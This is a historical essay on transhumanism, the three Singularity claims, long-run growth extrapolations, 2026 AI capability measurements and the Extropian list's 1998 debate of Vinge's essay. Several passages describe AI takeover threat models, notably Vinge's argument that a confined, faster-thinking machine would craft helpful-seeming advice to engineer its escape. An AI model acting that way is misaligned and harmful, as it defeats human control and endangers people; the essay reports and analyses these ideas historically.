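# Transhumanism, the Singularity and the intellectual origins of concern about AI risk

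## What transhumanists hoped for and what they called the Singularity

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing, death and the limits of intelligence. A small movement formed around it in California in the 1980s and grew in the 1990s, largely by e-mail. Many members expected technology to transform the world, perhaps within their lifetimes, and called this transformation the Singularity. Some later feared that the machines at the centre of this transformation would end humanity. Part of today's concern about artificial intelligence (AI) developed in this movement, before philosophers and computer scientists restated it for universities, laboratories and governments.

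Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, edited the movement's main reference document, *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003). It defines transhumanism as both a movement and a field of study. The movement holds that fundamentally improving the human condition is possible and desirable, chiefly through technologies that end ageing and increase people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. The field studies the potential benefits and dangers of these technologies. An earlier definition by Max More, who co-founded the optimistic and largely libertarian strand of the movement called Extropianism, left out the dangers. More wrote it in 1990 and repeats it in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*. It refers to "the continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" beyond its human form. Because this phrase covers intelligent life in general, a thinking machine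 that outgrew its makers could fulfil it as well as an improved human could.

A posthuman is a being whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. Bostrom's FAQ allows for three kinds: a wholly artificial intelligence, a human mind copied onto a computer and then improved, and a biological human after many smaller augmentations. Bostrom warns there that the word does not imply that no humans are left. Ten years later, *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up* (Bostrom, 2013) defined the term more narrowly as a human being with at least one posthuman capacity, and looked at three such capacities: healthspan, cognition and emotion. This definition excludes a machine built from scratch. The wider one is more revealing for the history of AI risk because it covers both the person who grows into something greater and the machine that might replace that person.

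Transhumanists had fairly specific hopes. Medicine would slow or repair ageing itself, whereas present treatments target one disease at a time. Cryonics would preserve people in liquid nitrogen, at −196 °C, after doctors had declared them dead, until later medicine could revive them. Molecular nanotechnology, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in *Engines of Creation* (1986), would use tiny machines that could also copy themselves to build objects with atomic precision. Drugs, genes or implants would improve people's thinking and moods. Uploading, or whole brain emulation, would scan the synapses of a particular brain and run the same computations on a computer. Space settlement would extend these technologies beyond the Earth, with uploaded minds travelling as signals at the speed of light.

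These hopes depended on one another. Transhumanists hoped nanotechnology would repair the cells of frozen patients and take brains apart for scanning. Superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost every field, would then invent whatever was still missing, and many transhumanists expected it before 2050. Bostrom reported that specialists commonly guessed the first general nanotechnological assembler would arrive around 2018, give or take a decade, but nobody has built one yet.

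### Forerunners before 1988

The word "transhumanism" is older than the movement. The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, is usually credited with coining it, but sources disagree on the date. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) found that he sketched the idea in February 1951 as a new religion for the future, and lectured on it that year. *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) corrects the often repeated date of 1927 and notes that the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall had used the term in 1940.

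Huxley's essay *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted in 2015) gave the word its best-known sense: "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He proposed to achieve this through better surroundings, education, population policy and techniques of spiritual development. Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, an anthropologist's survey of the movement, finds it odd that the essay omits space travel and reproductive technology, since Huxley speculated about both elsewhere. Huxley was also a eugenicist, as critics of the later movement still point out. Later transhumanists seldom discuss him at length. Dunér nevertheless argues for a continuity in the idea that humans should take control of their own evolution, and Farman sees a more awkward one. Huxley made humanity the agent of a cosmic process larger than itself, a role that could pass to a successor, and some later transhumanists imagined machines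 taking it over.

*The Prospect of Immortality*, by the American physics teacher Robert Ettinger, launched cryonics in the 1960s and considered whether a personality might carry on in a machine. In 1972 Ettinger wrote of "transhumanity" without referring to Huxley. Few people volunteered to be frozen, but according to Farman cryonics drew in space enthusiasts, biologists, science-fiction readers and, most important for what followed, computer scientists. The Iranian-born writer Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, attracted a following through his books and his teaching in New York and Los Angeles. He used "transhuman" to mean a transitional human, recognisable by signs such as prostheses, constant travel and plastic surgery, though Bostrom thought these signs dubious.

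### Three claims under one name

The word Singularity was also used loosely at first. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann had described technological progress as approaching some "essential singularity" in history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularized the term with a 1993 essay. By 2007 it had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and by then a leading voice on the subject, sorted them into three claims, each with a modest and a strong form. He complained that people kept mixing the three together (Yudkowsky 2007).

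Accelerating change is the claim that technological progress as a whole speeds up along a regular curve. The modest version is that existing technology helps people develop new technology, so change is faster now than in the past and people's linear intuitions mislead them. The strong version adds that the curves are smooth enough to predict fairly precisely when future inventions, including AI, will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate.

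Suppose that this claim is true, and that technology keeps improving at the same exponential rate for another century, during which machines become more skilled than people. Each better design is harder to find than the last, so the machines' extra skill only maintains the old pace of progress, and they carry out tasks that people understand. Change would then have accelerated as predicted, but without an intelligence explosion, and people could have foreseen the broad course of events.

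The prediction limit is the claim that humans cannot foresee events after greater-than-human intelligence exists. This is what Vinge originally meant by the Singularity, and Yudkowsky called it the "event horizon". The modest form is only that such a future would differ in kind from anything familiar. The strong form is that it is absolutely unpredictable, since anyone who could tell where Deep Blue (the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997) would move next would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. This claim too could be true without the others. Progress could slow almost to a halt, so that a laboratory needs two centuries to build one machine far cleverer than any human. Even if its materials allowed nothing better, so that it never designed a successor, people would still have no idea what it would do.

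The intelligence explosion is the claim that machines able to design better machines would set off rapid, repeated improvement. The statistician I. J. Good put it forward in 1965. In Yudkowsky's strong form of the claim, the process resembles a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement led to only 0.9 others, the first would produce a total of about ten, including itself (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), and the process would die out. If each led to more than one, the process would grow until it reached physical limits.

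An intelligence explosion does not depend on either of the other two claims. One program might rewrite itself from human level to far beyond it within a month, even after decades of stagnation in most of technology. If its makers gave it the single aim of proving theorems, and it kept that aim, they could predict that it would prove a great many theorems without being able to predict the proofs. Similarly, a spectator who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still bet that it will win.

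Yudkowsky held that the three modest claims support each other while the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the strong prediction limit, which rules out such forecasts, and the strong intelligence explosion, which would push growth above the trend. Bostrom's FAQ had made part of this point four years earlier, noting that abrupt change and unpredictable change are logically distinct and that unpredictability needs a separate argument.

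Even the idea of an intelligence explosion does not specify how fast the change would happen. *What are the differences between a singularity*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks an explosion is very likely but expects a slow transition. It also reports that Yudkowsky now thinks humans improving AI in ordinary ways could produce large enough leaps before any machine improves itself.

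### The danger and the standing of the idea

The concern about AI risk is that a very capable system with the wrong goals could kill humanity or permanently disempower it, even if it did not hate people. If a system plans, invents and persuades better than people do, and human welfare is not among its aims, then people matter to it only as a help or a hindrance, and they may be unable to stop it once they notice. Bostrom's 2003 FAQ describes nearly the same danger, a superintelligence whose goals amount to "indifference or hostility to human welfare". It also warns that the first superintelligence might serve only its programmers or the company that paid for it. But AI was only one of the dangers the FAQ listed. Destructive nanotechnology came first and took up the most space, and the FAQ said that AI systems of the time and their near-term successors posed no threat to human existence.

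Concern about AI risk depends on the three Singularity claims much less than its history suggests. It does not require accelerating change, since a dangerous system could arrive late and without following any predicted trend. An intelligence explosion would make matters worse by leaving little time for correction, but a system that humans had improved step by step could also have the wrong goals. The strong prediction limit, which holds that nobody can say anything about what follows superintelligence, undermines the concern because it rules out saying that superintelligence would be dangerous. Anyone arguing for the danger therefore had to give up part of the original meaning of "Singularity".

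An idea's standing is how seriously universities, AI researchers, funders and governments treat it, whether or not it is true. When that standing changes, the evidence is in how people argue for the idea, where they publish, what vocabulary they use, who is willing to sign their name to it, and how much funding it gets.

When an argument about the Singularity is set out as premises and a conclusion, academics can point to any part that fails. Yudkowsky objected that the old Extropian FAQ had defined the Singularity as the time when technological development is fastest, a definition from which nothing followed.

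The transhumanist FAQ began as a mailing-list text and later became a book chapter. In *FAQ*, a message of 14 July 1998 to the Extropian mailing list, Bostrom (1998) arranged the questions and asked subscribers for answers, including one-liners. The World Transhumanist Association published version 2.1 in 2003. An extract then appeared in a scholarly volume on religion and the body as *Introduction—The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2014), which repeated the second part of the definition word for word and added no new reasoning there.

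The Oxford English Dictionary added "transhumanism" in 2008, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist organisation, welcomed in *OED adds "transhumanism"* (2008). A dictionary entry shows only that a word is in use. Technical writers often prefer narrower terms than "the Singularity". Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* sorts explosions by what AI must improve to keep progress accelerating: software alone, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production. Readers can ask for data on each of these feedback loops, which they couldn't do for "the Singularity".

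Signatures are informative because signers risk their reputations, and they count most when the signer has no previous tie to the movement. Money is the easiest of the five to misread. The American government spent more than 600 million dollars on its nanotechnology programme in 2002, but Bostrom conceded that only a small part of it went to work relevant to assemblers. The funders had adopted Drexler's word without funding most of his idea. Spending on AI needs the same check of what the money paid for.

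### Turning points, 1965 to 2026

- 1965: I. J. Good publishes his paper on the first "ultraintelligent machine".
- 1986: Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*.
- 1988: Max More and Tom Morrow bring out the first issue of *Extropy*.
- 1993: Vinge publishes "The Coming Technological Singularity".
- 1998: The Extropian list debates Vinge's Singularity; Bostrom and David Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association.
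- 2000: Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.
- 2002: Bostrom publishes "Existential Risks".
- 2005: Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*; Oxford opens the Future of Humanity Institute under Bostrom.
- 2010: The philosopher David Chalmers publishes an analysis of the Singularity in an academic journal.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2015: AI researchers sign an open letter on robust and beneficial AI.
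- 2023: Leading AI scientists and company heads sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- 2024: Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute; Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres publish their critique of the "TESCREAL" movements.
- 2026: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declares that the world is now in the singularity.

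## The argument from accelerating growth

Supporters of the strong form of accelerating change claimed they could predict dates. They took a quantity with a long record, such as world population, economic output or the price of computing, fitted a curve to it, and extended the curve until growth became faster than anything people had experienced. What this method can show depends partly on the kind of curve, because some curves only become very steep while others reach infinity on a particular date.

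### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its growth rate stays the same. Savings that earn 2% a year double about every 35 years, whether the account holds ten dollars or ten million. They will eventually exceed any given sum, but they are finite on every date.

Growth is hyperbolic when the growth rate rises with the quantity itself. In the simplest case the rate is proportional to the quantity:

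dx/dt = kx²

If x starts at 1, the solution is x = 1/(1 − kt). If k is 0.02 a year, growth starts at 2% a year, as in the savings account, but reaches 4% when x is 2 and 8% when x is 4. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. Each later doubling also takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take 50 years in total.

| Year | Hyperbolic growth | Steady 2% growth |
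|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 2 | 1.65 |
| 37.5 | 4 | 2.12 |
| 43.75 | 8 | 2.40 |
| 50 | infinite | 2.72 |

The two columns are fairly close for the first half of the period, so someone with a short or rough record could easily mistake one kind of growth for the other.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) writes the general equation as dy/dt = sy^(1+B). Growth is exponential if B is zero and follows the example above if B is one. For any B greater than zero, however small, y goes to infinity at a finite date.

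### The doomsday equation of 1960

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published a hyperbolic fit to world population in the journal *Science*. They used 24 estimates, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and arrived at this formula for the number of people N in year t:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

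"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" gives a formula for world population whose denominator reaches zero on the date in the title. The formula typically differed from population estimates by only about 7%.

Von Foerster and his colleagues also had a reason for expecting this shape. In most species crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food and space. Humans communicate, so a larger population can pool its efforts and copy more inventions, and they supposed that this helped it keep its members alive. They therefore expected food to keep up, and their great-great-grandchildren to be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* treated the equations as earnest and scholarly. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, suspects that von Foerster and his colleagues were partly joking, because they chose Friday the 13th as the date.

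The formula held up for decades. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. In 1994, halfway to doomsday, population was again ahead of the curve, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* But the growth rate had already peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and by 2020 it had fallen by half. To stay on the curve, population had to grow each year by about 99% divided by the number of years left, which from about 1980 was more than the 1968 record. The early lead hid the slowdown for a while, and *End of the world in 2026?*, an online explainer, says population fell behind the curve around 2000. By early October 2026 the formula required about 1.7 trillion people, while the actual population was a little over eight billion.

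The change came about because people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, not because of famine or crowding. For most of history, extra output had meant more surviving children. The formula had closely fit two thousand years of data, but the data gave no sign of this change because they included no earlier period in which most of the world was rich enough to behave that way. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* thought any model of early growth would naturally fail like this and saw little in it to ponder.

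### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) used as its central evidence a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second a thousand dollars would buy. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where doubling at a steady rate would have produced a straight line. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

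Kurzweil accepted that each individual technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But computing had already moved from electromechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and each new technology had taken over as the old one stalled.

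His mathematical model has two steps. Better computers help engineers design still better ones, so knowledge grows in proportion to computing power and the result is exponential. He then let spending on computers grow exponentially too. These assumptions give a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially with time. (The general formula he printed simplifies to an exponential in t², which is gentler, but the one he fitted to the data is a true double exponential.)

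A double exponential never reaches infinity, and Kurzweil said in 2001 that growth rates would stay finite. His Singularity is therefore a threshold he chose, unlike von Foerster's doomsday, which was the date at which an equation broke down. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he set it at 2045, when he expected a thousand dollars to buy a billion times the computing power of all human brains combined.

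The other famous date is 2029, when Kurzweil expects human-level AI. He told Science Friday that he made this prediction in 1999. He estimated the brain's capacity at 20 million billion calculations per second (100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, each performing 200 calculations) and said that even a large error in this figure would move the date by only a few years. With yearly doubling, a tenfold error shifts it by a little over three years. Errors about software could shift it much further. He granted that hardware alone was not enough, and he favoured copying the brain's design, which microscopic robots would scan from inside by 2030. He now counts language models as progress, but they were not developed by scanning the brain.

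Kurzweil then extended his argument from computing to technology as a whole. He showed similar curves for memory, DNA sequencing, communications and the number of internet hosts, and concluded that the law covers "all of technology, indeed any true evolutionary process". He wrote that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The evidence for this broader claim is much weaker, because progress in general has no unit of measurement comparable to calculations per dollar. *Against the singularity hypothesis* requires any such hypothesis to name the quantity that is supposed to accelerate. Kurzweil's charts also come mostly from information technology. Roodman offers a counterexample from aviation, which changed far less in the fifty years after the Moon landing and the first commercial flights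 of the Boeing 747 than in the fifty years before.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates and declared the Singularity on schedule. He reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, which implies a doubling about every 16 months. But in 2001 he had put the doubling time at one year and falling, and his fitted formula implies growth of roughly 200,000-fold over the same period. By his own figures, computing kept growing exponentially, but its growth rate did not keep increasing. That continued increase was what had distinguished his law from an ordinary Moore's law.

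Kurzweil's 2029 forecast for human-level AI has held up better. In an interview quoted by ZME Science, he called that date conservative because Elon Musk was by then expecting human-level AI within two years, though he allowed that a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays, might take some years longer. If human-level AI arrives around 2029, he will have been right about AI, but that would not show that all technology accelerates along a regular curve.

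### Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's model

Economists measure growth beyond computers with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought that its history looked more like a few long periods of steady exponential growth, with jumps between them, than like a single bending curve. He described the idea to the Extropian mailing list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) and developed it in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which he revised several times in 2000.

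In his preferred version, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years. Farming overtook it around 4900 BC and doubled every 909 years. The industrial economy has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, but he dated its dominance only from 2020 because the transition to it was so gradual. Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the last. After another jump of the same size, the world economy would double about every two weeks, and he thought this might well happen within a century. In the December 2000 version, he wrote of a doubling time of days, but added that the pattern only "weakly suggests" it.

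Hanson tested the approach by fitting his models only to data up to 1900. A simpler version with four exponentials predicted that output would increase 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred version predicted only a 22-fold increase. That version also implied that growth should have sped up after 2000, with the doubling time falling from about 15 years towards 6.3. World output actually took 19 years to double from 2000, according to Roodman's figures.

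Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, returned to the single curve and analysed it using standard economics. An economy might start with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and technology that makes them twice as productive doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, the next generation raises each input from 2 to 6, which multiplies output by nine, to 36. Growth speeds up because a richer society produces more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once.

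Most students learn the growth model that Robert Solow developed in the 1950s. It avoids this outcome and produces steady growth only because it assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich society becomes.

Roodman fitted his equation to estimates of world product from 10,000 BC to 2019 and added random shocks, so that chance events such as plagues could delay or hasten the process. He estimated B at 0.55, which means that, ignoring depreciation, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. In the fitted model, output goes to infinity in a median year of 2047, plus or minus 16 years, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That probability assumes that the equation has the right form. Roodman, who did not believe in infinite output, took the result as a sign that growth is unstable and might one day surge, most plausibly through AI, or collapse.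 In a version of the model where the economy uses up natural resources, the boom ends in a crash.

He also checked how well his model predicted each data point from the earlier ones. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its forecasts, so the industrial revolution was a sharper break than a smooth curve allows. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model implies. This recent mismatch matters more for a forecast of 2047, because recent decades should already show growth accelerating toward it.

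### From a curve to a prediction

Forecasters have the most freedom when they extrapolate from lists of milestones. Roodman credits the French writer François Meyer as perhaps the first to propose a law of acceleration in history. In 1947 Meyer based his law on four upswings in human development, dated 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. Each interval is about 40% as long as the one before, and if that pattern continues, the upswings converge around 2180. If the 550 BC upswing is left out, the same calculation has them converging around 1835, before Meyer was born. People also remember recent events in finer detail than ancient ones, so almost any list of turning points will appear to speed up towards the present.

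Population and output figures avoid that problem, but more than one curve fits them. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that moving doomsday to about 2100 and raising the exponent to 1.17 also gives a reasonable fit. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found that the date at which the curve reaches infinity depends on which centuries are used to fit it. Data from AD 500 to 1000 give a date of about 2100, while data from 1300 to 1950 give one in the later twentieth century. Hanson's best hyperbola reached infinity in 2004, with an average error of 10%, against 1.8% for his four exponentials. That comparison somewhat favors the exponentials, since four of them have more adjustable parameters than one hyperbola.

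The three long-run studies are also not independent of one another. Most people before 1800 lived near subsistence, so economists estimate early world product largely by multiplying a guess at the population by a subsistence income. For most of the period they studied, Hanson and Roodman were therefore fitting much the same population history that von Foerster used.

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, set out to examine the claim that the growth rate tended to rise with the size of the economy from the Neolithic until the twentieth century. In a comment, Roodman objected that the essay mostly tested whether B equals one, when any B above zero leads to a singularity. He is right about the mathematics, but someone who thinks growth came in separate jumps can accept that it was faster after each jump and still deny that one value of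 B fits the whole record.

Physical limits rule out infinite growth, but they are a weaker objection to the prediction of a very large change. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) points out that all energy use ends as heat, so even unlimited fusion power would eventually warm the planet too much. He argues that superintelligence might loosen such constraints, but that faster growth could soon cancel the gain. Kurzweil argued that computing would not come near its physical limits this century. Hanson argued that a new growth mode in which the economy doubled every two years could go through twenty doublings, more than any earlier mode, and still be over in forty years. Twenty doublings would make the economy about a million times larger. To rule out a transformation, a critic would have to show that a limit takes effect early, and the heat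 argument alone does not show when it would.

A bigger difficulty is that a trend continues only as long as its cause does. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by one of Roodman's colleagues, describes the likely cause as a loop in which more output supports more people, who have more ideas, which raise output. If ideas get harder to find, steady growth needs a population that keeps growing exponentially. Accelerating growth needs rising output to produce more people, and that stopped happening as families got richer. This account explains why growth at the technological frontier has not risen since about 1880, and why economists who take the long-run data seriously keep coming back to AI. If machines could do research, output could buy more researchers again, which would restore the loop. Whether this would speed up growth depends on how quickly ideas get harder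 to find, which cannot be determined from population history.

Defenders have a good answer to anyone who finds all this absurd, which is that expecting 2% growth for ever is also an extrapolation, and from a shorter record. American income per head has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and Roodman notes that economists have no simple theory of why. The best candidate explanation is population growth, but in the United States that fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per head kept growing at about the same rate. Some defenders go much further. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* treats the 1960 fit as evidence that simple laws govern social evolution, which is hard to maintain when the best-known of those laws failed within about forty years. The more modest claim that growth rates have changed enormously before and could do so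 again is better supported, but it doesn't give a date for the next change.

### AI progress in 2026

Recent measurements of AI are more detailed than anything Kurzweil had. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, which is roughly the same pace (Epoch AI, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). The index therefore shows one increase in speed followed by steady progress.

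METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, and later estimates by others put the doubling time at about four months. By May the best models had exceeded the range that the test could measure reliably. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with METR's current tasks.

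The data cannot support extending these curves to a date, even though the hyperbola in the first example also produces a shrinking doubling time. A hyperbola, a double exponential and a single jump to a faster exponential all fit one change of pace about equally well, and METR ran out of tasks just where those curves would begin to diverge. Epoch's index points also have no natural unit, so a straight line on the index could correspond to exponential growth in what AI can do for people, or to slower or faster growth.

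Both series also cover one technology over a few years, during which companies greatly increased their spending on it. That increase matters because the second layer of acceleration in Kurzweil's own model came entirely from rising spending, and spending cannot outgrow the economy for long unless AI makes the economy grow faster. Evidence of such an effect would appear in research output and economic growth, which neither Epoch's index nor METR's time horizon measures.

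## The Extropian mailing list and its 1998 debate on Vinge

Growth curves are little help in predicting what would happen once machines were cleverer than people. In the 1990s the Extropians, a group that had formed around the small Californian magazine *Extropy*, argued about this more persistently than anyone else. Max More, a philosopher from England, and the lawyer Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, published the first issue in 1988. They chose the title as the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics, and used it to mean growth in intelligence, information, energy and opportunity. A few years later they founded the Extropy Institute, which held conferences and ran an e-mail list.

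More wrote down the group's outlook as a set of principles and kept revising them. The 1993 version had five: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Boundless expansion meant that people should accept no fixed limit on their lifespan, intelligence or spread into space. Dynamic optimism meant expecting that problems could be solved and working to solve them. Spontaneous order, the political principle, was the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that people coordinate better by trading and making agreements freely than under a planner's direction. By 1998 More had replaced it with "open society", which non-libertarians could accept more easily.

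The list ran from 1991 until 2003, when a successor replaced it, and the institute closed in 2006. Contributors to the list included More, Robin Hanson, the Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, and Nick Bostrom, then a doctoral student in London. Hal Finney, a cryptographer who later received the first Bitcoin payment, also wrote there, as did Wei Dai, a computer engineer who proposed an electronic currency in 1998, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who turned nineteen that September.

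The list's libertarian politics influenced even technical discussions. Alexander Chislenko, who worked on AI, described his ideal future as a free market of minds whose goals nobody coordinates by force. Damien Sullivan, another regular, suggested that superhuman intelligence already existed in the Western market economy, since companies build Boeing 747s that no single person fully understands. The novelist David Brin was more sceptical and placed the hope that encrypted messages would set everyone free in a long line of such dreams, after eugenics, nuclear power too cheap to meter and the space colonies of the 1970s.

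Subscribers quoted each other line by line and liked to examine analogies in detail. A selection of fifteen posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) includes a good example. Many people on the list said that posthumans would be to humans as humans are to insects, and concluded that nobody could predict anything about them. Finney replied that insects understand nothing at all, so the comparison has to be about something insects can do. Their instincts contain a rough model of the world that works fairly well for dealing with humans. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people with nets, while lice and cockroaches thrive around humans. People might therefore foresee some simple facts about posthumans without following their thoughts. This is a fair answer to the claim that prediction is hopeless, but not a reassuring one, because people would most want to predict events like a farmer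 ploughing up a meadow, which a butterfly cannot foresee.

### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vernor Vinge says in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* that he first wrote about the Singularity in print in January 1983, in the magazine *Omni*. He set out the idea in full ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

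Vinge saw four ways this might happen. Researchers might build a computer that was awake and more intelligent than any human. A large computer network might wake up, together with its users. People might become so closely connected to their computers that they themselves counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. He gave the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but three of the four needed much better computers and would fail together if hardware stopped improving. In notes he added to the essay in 2003, included in the reprint Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, he conceded that the biological route also depended on computers, though less directly.

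Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years. Vinge therefore wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He still thought the range reasonable in 2003.

Vinge's evidence allowed a much wider range of dates than his window. He reported on a 1992 workshop where most participants expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most scientists believed, in which case computers might fall short by as much as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, those two estimates are about 46 years apart, nearly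 twice the length of Vinge's window.

Vinge based his case for a runaway on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to test each variation in the real world. Humans can simulate the results of an action in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run such simulations faster still, and could use them to design better machines. Vinge quoted I. J. Good's passage on the intelligence explosion, but wrote that Good had not followed the idea to its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

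Vinge drew the idea of a limit on prediction from his experience as a novelist. Science-fiction writers had once set their wonders millions of years in the future, but when they extrapolated carefully, they now met an "opaque wall" only decades away. This is evidence that such stories had become hard to write, but a story needs characters readers can follow and a forecast does not. Vinge also described what lay beyond the wall in some detail. He expected minds to exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and parts of a self to be copied or merged with others. Ideas of good and evil that assume separate and lasting minds would then no longer fit.

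Vinge thought no one could prevent the Singularity, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that if one country banned it, another would get there first. He also rejected Eric Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. One week of the masters' time would give the prisoner about 19,000 years to think of helpful advice that would also lead to the prisoner's escape. Vinge thought building rules into the machine would fail too, since rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would prefer the version without them.

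Vinge called a human-like mind that merely ran faster "weak superhumanity", and the confinement argument requires only this kind. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in quality. He pointed out that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would probably never arrive at a human insight.

Vinge's essay already outlined most of the later worries about AI. He listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible outcomes, and thought it might not be the most frightening one. Just as humans use animals, a superhuman civilisation might keep minds of human ability as components, some of them so single-minded that we would consider a person like that mad. Vinge didn't explain why the machines would want any of this. He inferred bad treatment from how people treat animals, and said very little about how a designer's choices might affect a machine's goals.

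Vinge had hoped to find a safer way in what he called intelligence amplification, using computers to improve people instead of building separate minds. He also thought it would be easier, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He suggested teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, software that lets a group work as a single organism, portable access to networks, and electrodes that carry signals into the brain. But on reviewing these ideas, he could not say that they were safer. Amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite", and because millions of years of deadly competition have shaped human nature, a machine built from scratch might turn out kinder.

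The essay also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. Engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, and people would enjoy a golden age without further progress. By 2003 Vinge thought he had missed the best objection, which concerned software. He half-jokingly proposed a law that a program's effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Each tenfold improvement in hardware then adds the same amount of effectiveness, so exponential progress in chips produces only linear progress in what computers can do.

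### Thirteen comments

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explained that conversations about the Singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. In 1998 he therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version specifically. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered each of them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join a discussion on the Extropian list.

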